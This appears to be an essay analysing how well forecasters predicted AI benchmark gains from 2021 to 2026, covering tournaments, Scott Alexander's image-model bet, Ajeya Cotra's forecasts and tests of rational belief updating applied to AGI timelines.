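The gap between specialists and the public can't explain every case, because some of the largest recent gains came on tests that specialists were watching closely. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People can solve all of its puzzle environments, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard harness.

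Which of these was the first demonstration is debatable, but the July result is the better candidate, because a score of 0.5% hardly shows an ability. Even so, the later gain was slightly larger than the first, at about 32 points compared with 30, and took six weeks instead of four months.

The rise in scores looks less surprising if each task depends on many steps going right. If ARC-AGI-3 consisted of 20-step tasks with equally hard, independent steps, the three scores would correspond to success rates of about 77%, 94% and 98% per step. The real environments aren't built that way, but the example illustrates how a model could go from very low scores to fairly good ones without any single dramatic change inside it. Even so, the per-step error rate would have fallen tenfold in under six months, which is very fast progress.

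Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose even more. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

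The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of all its problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The errors could have made the early models look worse than they were. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best early model would have solved about 9% of the sound ones instead of 5%. The correction can therefore account for only a few percentage points of a rise of more than 90.

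Observers reacted strongly to these gains, judging by the headlines. QbitAI's title is triumphant, and Live Science reported OpenAI's claim that the world had entered the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Much of the argument about ARC-AGI-3 was over what the result meant. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, based on its 99.9% score with a specialised harness. The Next Web responded with *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus disputed that it was, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

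GPT-5 got a different reaction a year earlier, when a small improvement led many journalists to ask whether progress was ending. A later gain can evidently still cause a stir if it is big enough and arrives quickly. But the 99.9% may have drawn attention away from the more informative rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, which was measured with the same harness throughout and would have been remarkable even if OpenAI had never published the higher number.

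A few headlines can't show how surprised people were, because news sites rarely cover a result their editors find unremarkable. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after the release to find out whether those people had expected the result.

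## Whether forecasters foresaw the later gains

Forecasts can show whether observers expected a gain if they were written down beforehand with probabilities, but headlines can't. Since 2021, several groups have collected such forecasts of AI progress, and enough of the deadlines have passed to compare the forecasts with the results.

### Scoring a forecast

Someone who predicts next year's best score on a test can spread their probability over a range of possible scores. The simplest way to judge the forecast is to find where the actual score x falls in that range. Its percentile is

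u = 100 × P(score ≤ x),

where P is the probability the forecaster gave beforehand. If the score lands at the 90th percentile, the forecaster had given only a 10% chance to anything higher.

Over many questions, results fall evenly across the percentiles of a calibrated forecaster's predictions, with about one in five above the 80th percentile and one in five below the 20th. If forecasters expect too little progress, too many results fall at high percentiles. If their ranges are too narrow, too many fall at both ends.

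One result above a forecaster's 80th percentile is weak evidence of poor calibration, since even a perfect forecaster should expect a fifth of results to land there. Five out of five would be very strong evidence if the results were independent, because the probability would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But a single breakthrough can raise many AI scores together, so five high results may be little stronger as evidence than one. Suppose there is a 15% chance that somebody finds a better training method this year, and that each of the five results has a 90% chance of landing above the 80th percentile if somebody does and about an 8% chance if nobody does. The overall chance for each result is still about 20%, so the forecaster is calibrated on every question, but the chance of five high results is now about 0.15 × 0.9⁵, or 9%.

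### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran an early test of this kind in mid-2021. He commissioned forecasts through the platform Hypermind from superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events in other fields. They gave probabilities for the best score on several benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

The forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, and it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students, they expected a rise from 7% to 13%, and the best score reached 50%. The forecasters had thought any score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, as the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper note in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*.

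The Hypermind forecasters predicted 52% on MATH by 2025. Steinhardt had expected even less, and wrote at the time that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. Models reached about that level three years early. Both large misses were on language benchmarks. Results on the contest's two vision benchmarks fell within the forecasters' ranges, one slightly above the central forecast and the other slightly below.

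The timing of the MATH result was partly luck. It came from Minerva, a Google model, in a paper that appeared one day before the deadline. The best previously published score was about 7%, so if the contest had closed two days earlier, a forecast of 13% would have been too high. The forecasters would still have been wrong later, since they did not expect a score like Minerva's until 2025, but a single paper can determine whether a one-year forecast turns out too high or too low.

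The next round of forecasts tested whether people had learned from the surprise. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own predictions for June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU, even though they had an extra month and could read his published reasoning. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would result from simply combining the strengths of two models that already existed.

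Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and could easily imagine them adding a total of 14 points. The actual gain was about 19. Most of the sources contributed, including larger models and better ways of getting a model to reason in steps, but he had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data.

Two results near the middle of the range are too few to show that anyone is calibrated, but Steinhardt did go from doubting that 50% was possible by 2025 to making a forecast whose range comfortably included the next year's results. He attributes part of the change to effort. The experts he criticised in 2022 had mostly given their opinions in hallway conversations, whereas the 2023 forecasts were formal and numerical, with small rewards for accuracy. A participant in the Hypermind contest offered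 another explanation in the comments, recalling that the first version of the site had limited how wide a range people could enter.

Surveys of researchers are less encouraging about the same period. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. Cotra and Piper judge the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated overall, though progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language. The experts thought AI would write simple sorting programs around 2026, but it did so in 2021. In the second survey, held in mid-2022 around the time of the Minerva result, experts still expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. So a few people who followed these benchmarks closely improved their forecasts, while the wider profession seems to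 have kept expecting too little.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger exercise began in the same year. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes on the first 38 questions to be settled.

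AI progressed faster than either group had expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
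| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold level at the IMO in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' average surprisal over the four outcomes was 2.2 bits, and the superforecasters' was 3.7. If the figures for the three tests are the probabilities forecasters gave to scores at least this high, all four outcomes fell at about the superforecasters' 80th percentile or above. If the outcomes were independent, this would happen to a calibrated forecaster about once in 600 times. But better language models contributed to all four, and two of the outcomes are about mathematics, so they perhaps count as one or two surprises rather than four.

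The low forecasts also plausibly share a cause. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only $100 million to $180 million, while Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who underestimated spending by that much would probably have set their forecasts too low on every benchmark.

The experts may have done better than the superforecasters partly because they already knew about Minerva. According to Steinhardt, Minerva reached 50% on MATH at about the time the superforecasters were submitting their first forecasts, which put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts sharply in the second stage, but the experts had started higher.

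The same forecasters were far too hopeful about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Their low forecasts for AI therefore reflect something about AI, or how much they knew about it, rather than a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

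### Alexander's bet on image models

Test scores settle forecasts about benchmarks. When people must judge a result by eye, they can find it hard to agree, as with Scott Alexander's bet on image models.

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in the spring of 2022. It could paint an astronaut, a fox and some lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. This was a failure of *compositionality*, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to disappear "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought solving them might be as hard as building human-level AI, and the two bet $100.

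Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet that Alexander would win if an image model could handle at least three of five difficult prompts by 1 June 2025. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven carrying a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. The model had ten attempts at each prompt, and at least one had to be right in every detail.

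In September 2022, Alexander counted three successes among pictures from Google's Imagen and published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. His readers objected. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his professional labellers to judge the pictures, and they accepted only one. What should have been a bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander agreed to wait before claiming he had won.

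Chen's team looked again in January 2024 and gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five. Alexander recalls that users of prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%, and that they were furious. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters. A "no" has a surprisal of 1.4 bits for a forecast of 62% and 3.3 bits for a forecast of 90%. These forecasters expected too much progress or too lenient a judge. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen remained confident that a model would win the bet by 2025.

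Alexander's prediction came true, though people still disagree about when. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, credited a later Google model with getting four of the five prompts right, with only four attempts at each. Alexander counted three in a set of Imagen 3 pictures from December 2024, which would have been enough to win the bet. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's image generator got all five right on the first attempt, and Gwern, whom the two bettors had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

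Alexander predicted in writing that image models would improve enough, but he expected it to take months. By a strict standard, it took between two and a half and three years. We also can't tell much about how confident he was from an even-odds bet, since it makes sense for anyone who puts their chances of winning above 50%.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but not that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander himself reported that the winning model failed on a harder prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. The two men had evidently been forecasting different things. Someone who expected models to pass the five prompts had foreseen the June 2025 result, but we can infer little from that about how they expected models to do on harder prompts.

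### The AI Digest survey of 2025

By the end of 2024, more people were making numerical forecasts of AI progress. AI Digest, which explains AI to the public, invited its newsletter readers and X followers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. About three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They are among the people most likely to have expected rapid progress.

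The table gives their median forecasts, as Epoch AI reports them. The last column gives the share of respondents whose 80% range contained the result, which should be about 80% if the respondents were calibrated.

| Question | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
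| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The forecasts for the five benchmarks were good. Two medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On average across the benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, very close to the ideal. However, only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Five results are also a small sample, however many people forecast them. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld score upwards from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the share in the OSWorld row may refer to the lower score.

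The near-perfect median on FrontierMath also hides two opposite errors. OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24%, while people were still filling in the survey. The median forecast was about 30% too low among those who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Epoch AI's writer also overestimated progress, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. A group's median can therefore suggest that the group foresaw a gain when few of its members did.

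The errors on the other tests have different explanations. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would invite scrutiny of the models' hacking abilities, so their error was partly about how companies would behave. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected developers to focus on a popular benchmark and scores to rise quickly towards the maximum. Their forecast of 88% was slightly higher than the 87% of problems that any model had ever solved in Epoch AI's own tests.

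AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. If the three were independent, the chance of that would be about 12% based on these forecasts. Many respondents had argued that a model would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI's writer thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the high rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and the forecasters were wrong not to expect that.

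The clearest miss was revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many respondents had expected it to double or triple. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was around $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Epoch AI's explanation is that forecasters could extend a trend in the benchmark data but had much less data on revenue.

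Cotra also took part and finished third. In January 2026 she reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue prediction, about $17 billion, was too low. Many others also expected at least as much technical progress in 2025 as occurred, but underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

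### Software and mathematics in 2026

In the same January post, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The longest METR had reported at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5.

She started from the trend between 2019 and 2025, when time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. Extending it gave somewhat under 20 hours. She chose a slightly higher median, 24 hours, because progress had perhaps been faster recently. That implied a doubling about every five months, counting from mid-January.

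By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated the new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In her retraction on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra, who by then worked at METR, warned against taking this figure literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, it had completed 14 at least once and four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of progress, AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

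Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, which would require a doubling in less than three months. That was far above the 80th percentile of the forecast she had published seven weeks earlier.

She had changed her mind, but her January forecast had not yet proved wrong. That forecast was about what METR would report, and she also doubted that METR could build new tasks fast enough to measure such long horizons. The forecast could therefore roughly match METR's reported figure even if the belief behind it was wrong.

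Cotra forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index by continuing its trend. She expected it to rise 15 points over the year, from 154 to 169, and by her account it had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year. Because the index is an average over many tests, someone who expected its rise could still misjudge AI progress in software.

Cotra had also made ten forecasts about practical tasks, two in each of five fields. In each field, she thought one task was about 80% likely to be achieved by the end of 2026 and a harder one about 20% likely. She scored the forecasts as of 13 August on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models.

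| Field | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an outstanding text adventure or visual novel: not done |
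| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO: done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and over the summer AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software had verified. She first thought this met the harder forecast too, but after other people pointed out that AI might not explain its results well enough to write the paper, she called the forecast beaten "in spirit". Games were slightly ahead, and logistics and video were about on schedule.

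Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year, and 60% of the period had passed, so an even pace would have produced roughly three. She had two clear successes and one probable one, which matches that pace. If the mathematics paper also counts, she has four, a third more than expected. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on that disputed case and on her sense of how easily the models had passed the others. Cotra also acknowledges that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and that several people she respects had told her in January that the forecasts were probably too bold.

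*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar experience with large software engineering (SWE) projects whose results are easy to check. Its author found Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 significantly better than he had expected. He didn't think this meant much by itself, since some models are bound to be larger improvements than others. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again.

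If two results are independent, a calibrated forecaster should see both land above the 80th percentile about 4% of the time. The author published no percentiles for these models, and two releases from the same company within three months probably had causes in common, so the second surprise is weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 4% figure suggests. But he also identified a specific mistake in his forecast. He had expected AI to handle projects with easily checked results that were about four times as long as the METR tasks it could handle, and he now put the ratio at about 20, and possibly well over 100.

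He wrote that he had not properly accounted for two ways AI benefits when tasks are easy to check. Developers can train a model on such tasks automatically, and the model can then write its own tests as it works and correct its code until they pass. A bad decision halfway through a project matters less if the model can find and fix it later. In two of his own trials, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on software projects, with an hour or two of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders.

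The results were much weaker where checking was hard. On a difficult AI research problem, the same setup made a few days to just over a week of progress, mainly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving considerably more slowly than other abilities. His surprise was therefore about one kind of task, but it also led him to nearly double his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

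### Whether the published misses are typical

Cotra's retraction and the Redwood essay both describe progress that beat the forecast, but posts like these may make forecasters seem more prone to underestimating progress than they are. People are more likely to write when something has surprised them, and faster progress than expected is more exciting news than a forecast that is on track. If twenty calibrated forecasters work on separate questions, on average four will see results above their 80th percentile and four will see results below their 20th. If only the first four publish, readers will see four misses in the same direction and may conclude that forecasters underestimate progress, even though all twenty are calibrated.

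The best protection against selective publishing is to decide in advance which forecasts to report. Alexander's bet required him to announce the result on his blog whether he won or lost. FRI reported every settled question in its tournament, including the ones on clean energy where forecasters were too hopeful, and AI Digest did the same for its survey. Cotra scored all ten of her practical forecasts, and had already admitted overestimating the 2025 benchmark results. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI between 2021 and 2025 comes mostly from these complete records, so selective publishing can't explain it. The evidence for 2026 is more vulnerable to selective publishing because more of it comes from people who chose when to write.

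A regular panel avoids this problem because its members answer on a schedule, not when something has surprised them. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one since 2025, asking AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for new forecasts every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from April and May 2026, found that experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. This finding points in the same direction as the retractions, although it concerns AI's effects more than its test scores and doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were unreasonable.

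Even complete records of forecasts are biased by the choice of questions. Researchers like to forecast new benchmarks on which AI does badly, and a score of 7% on MATH had far more room to rise than to fall. A careful forecaster can allow for this by making the upper part of the range very wide, but the Hypermind forecasters did not.

### Which gains forecasters had priced in

Superforecasters, Steinhardt and, as far as the surveys show, most researchers did not foresee the gains in language models up to mid-2022. A year later, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd foresaw the next gains on MATH and MMLU, but the Hypermind forecasters still did not foresee those on MMLU. In light of this difference, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends regular tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months. It recommends keeping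 separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, so that people know whose longer-term forecasts deserve more weight.

People who followed AI closely expected most of the benchmark gains of 2025, though they underestimated progress in cybersecurity and set their revenue forecasts far too low. The forecasters who expected a win in 2023 on image models overestimated progress. For 2026, Cotra's forecasts were about right for video and logistics, but progress in mathematics and in software that is easy to check went well beyond what she and the Redwood author had expected.

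A claim to have foreseen a gain is therefore most believable when the gain was on a well-known benchmark with several earlier scores and the forecast was made only a year or so ahead. It is much less believable when the gain came from a new method, as with Minerva, or was in something few people had been measuring, as with revenue. A few people may have foreseen even those gains, but they should be able to produce the forecast.

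## Whether forecasts move too much or too little after a release

Whether someone reacts sensibly to a release doesn't depend on whether they forecast it correctly. A forecaster who was right can still change their mind far more than the result warrants. We can't compare each person's update with the correct one, because nobody knows what the correct credence in advanced AI by 2035 was just after GPT-4 came out. Two economists have found a way to look for errors in updating without knowing the correct credence.

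### A test of how far beliefs move

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something. They define *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

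This follows from the martingale property. Write p₀ for today's credence and p₁ for tomorrow's. Because p₁ must average out at p₀,

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = E[p₁²] − p₀²,

and the expected fall in uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)], simplifies to the same expression. Once a question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so total movement should average p₀(1 − p₀).

Here are two possible histories of a credence that started at 50%, on a question that resolved as yes.

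| Credence over time | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 50, 90, 40, 95, 30, 100% | 1.63 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster seems to update too little and the second too much, though a perfect forecaster could also have produced the first path. Suppose that each of the five releases could have been a decisive failure that sent the credence to zero, with a probability of 1 in 6 at the first release, 1 in 7 at the second, and so on to 1 in 10 at the last. Each success then justifies a rise of exactly ten points, and the chance of five successes in a row is 50%. The other half of the time, the credence falls to zero at one of the releases, and the average movement is 0.45. The average over both halves is 0.25, as it should be. Someone who saw only the successful half would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was slow to update.

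Augenblick and Rabin show that too much movement in a single path can prove an error, but too little never can. They prove that a perfect forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of movement above 2.07, and their simulations suggest the true 5% cutoff is nearer 1.31. The jumpy path's movement falls between the two figures, so it is suspicious but not conclusive.

The test works much better on many questions at once. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The same people tended to move too much throughout the year. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed only about 5% excess movement.

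As a rule of thumb, they recommend the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 50% contributes 0.25 on average, so a study of AI forecasts would need at least a dozen such questions, with each person's credence recorded repeatedly until the answer was known. The test is also poor at detecting a bad starting point. Someone whose initial credence in rapid progress was far too low, as the Hypermind forecasters' apparently was in 2021, could still pass by reacting correctly to every later result.

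### Weak and strong evidence

People seem to revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people to judge which of two equally likely states was true after seeing a signal of known reliability. A signal that is right 90% of the time should raise a person's confidence in the state it indicates from 50% to 90%. People reacted too strongly to signals less than about 64% reliable, and too weakly to more reliable ones.

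In the fitted curve, the perceived strength of a signal is 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is its true strength, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds. The table applies this formula to someone who starts at 50%.

| Credence the evidence warrants | Credence the curve predicts |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 94% |

If this carries over to AI, a shocked observer may still not have changed their beliefs enough. In the earlier invented example, credence that a method scales should have risen from 20% to 82% after a successful first demonstration, and to 93% after a later gain. Someone who followed the curve would reach only 64% and then 82%. The later gain would move them by 18 percentage points instead of 11, because they had updated too little on the first result. We would expect the opposite if people stopped noticing later gains.

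However, the participants knew exactly how reliable each signal was, which nobody knows about an AI demonstration. Evidence from real markets is less direct but supports the same conclusion. In more than 5 million sports bets, and in options on the S&P 500 share index, Augenblick and colleagues found that prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was not very informative, and too little near the end. People who revise a date for advanced AI after every minor release are reacting to weak news about a distant outcome, so we should suspect them of revising too much.

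### Why a good forecaster's date keeps slipping

Most public forecasts of advanced AI give a median date instead of a credence, and the movement test doesn't work on dates. Large repeated swings in a credence are improbable because it has to stay between 0% and 100%, but an expected date has no such limits. If a technology might arrive next year or in 500 years, modest evidence can justify moving the average by decades.

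Median dates also move later as time passes, even without news. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a perfect forecaster thinks a system is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years. The median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without the system, nine equally likely years remain and the median becomes the middle of 2031. Each further year without the system adds another six months.

The forecast can satisfy the martingale property even though the forecaster can predict that the date will probably slip, because the expected change is zero. There was a 10% chance that the system would arrive in 2026, which would have brought the date forward by four and a half years on average. That exactly balances the 90% chance of slipping by six months. Observers see only the slips until the event happens.

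### Metaculus after GPT-4

Metaculus has asked forecasters for years when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, reported that the community's median forecast had moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 about a year before the article, and then to January 2026. On a harder question, which also requires the system to have robotic skills, the median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year.

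GPT-4 can't account for all of the shift, because DALL-E 2, Minerva and ChatGPT appeared in the same year. The number of forecasters on the first question also grew from about 20 to 747 by the time of the article, so part of the shift may have come from new people with different views.

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* was still open after January 2026. Its median forecast in February 2025 was 21 October 2027. Metaculus (July 2026), in its list of questions on AGI, gave 23 August 2028. The median had moved ten months later during a period of rapid progress, which might seem to show that forecasters had become disillusioned.

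Waiting alone would have moved the crowd's date later, and we can estimate by how much. In February 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by late December 2025 and a 75% chance by the end of March 2032. Suppose a forecaster with those beliefs learned only that no such system had appeared in the next 17 months. If we spread the probability evenly between the published dates, about a third of the total would have fallen before late July 2026, and the new median would be some time in 2030. The actual median was about two years earlier than that. So even though the crowd's date moved later, the evidence it received apparently pointed, on balance, to faster progress than it had expected. The estimate is rough, because the even spread is an assumption and a few hundred more people had joined the crowd.

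The wording of the question matters too. In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Leong (2023) wondered whether the sudden shift in forecasts was the "fire alarm" for AGI. A commenter, Erich Grunewald, replied that people were forecasting when AI would pass a specific list of tests. One system must pass a particular kind of Turing test, do well on a language benchmark and a school mathematics exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The date could be later just because AI companies don't bother with the video game.

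Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, had looked at the accuracy of Metaculus' earlier forecasts. On 13 AI questions, the community's predictions a year before resolution had an average squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. Thirteen questions is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to treat the crowd's median as the forecast everyone else should have made.

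### Surveys and models

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out that the 352 experts who answered AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected AI to write high-school history essays in 2023. Yet the 2022 respondents still thought this was years away. A somewhat later forecast would have been reasonable if six years had passed without such a system, but GPT-3 had been writing fluent prose for two years by then. The 2022 respondents seem to have given this too little weight. The surveys can't show that any individual updated badly, though, because they compare groups of experts rather than following the same people.

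Forecasts based on explicit models are easier to examine, because we can see which input caused a revision. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would require and how soon developers would have it. Her median date was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, moved the date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave 2030.

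Most of the last change came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected improved algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Closing the roughly trillionfold gap in the models takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

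The original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. By the martingale property, a credence of 10% should rise to 50% at most one time in five, so the revision is some evidence that Cotra reasoned badly, but not proof. She had said algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that the model treated important inputs as fixed values, which made its range of dates too narrow. A wider range would have made the later update smaller.

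The same sensitivity can move a forecast date earlier or later. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures team, which Kokotajlo leads, that AI would seriously accelerate its own development once its time horizon reached between a few weeks and a few months. Going from 16 hours to 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, takes five doublings. That is 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 20 if it doubles every four. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, a range that changes the result by two and a half months. METR's correction to its recent horizons, which lowered some by 20%, would make the date over a month later, even though the AI systems themselves hadn't changed.

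### The change of mood in 2026

In early 2026, Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast published an explanation of why people expected AGI later than they had a year before. He now says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever released. He recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that in October 2025 people thought AI agents were too unreliable to use and considered GPT-5 a flop, though it was on trend. Within two months, programmers using Claude Opus 4.5 were saying that agents could finish large projects alone.

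Wiblin also admits that the Epoch Capabilities Index had shown steady, rapid progress throughout, and suggests that the surprising part was how surprised everyone had been. This fits the pattern of overreacting to weak evidence. But nobody could have used the index to predict exactly when agents would become reliable enough to be worth using, so some of the shock was justified.

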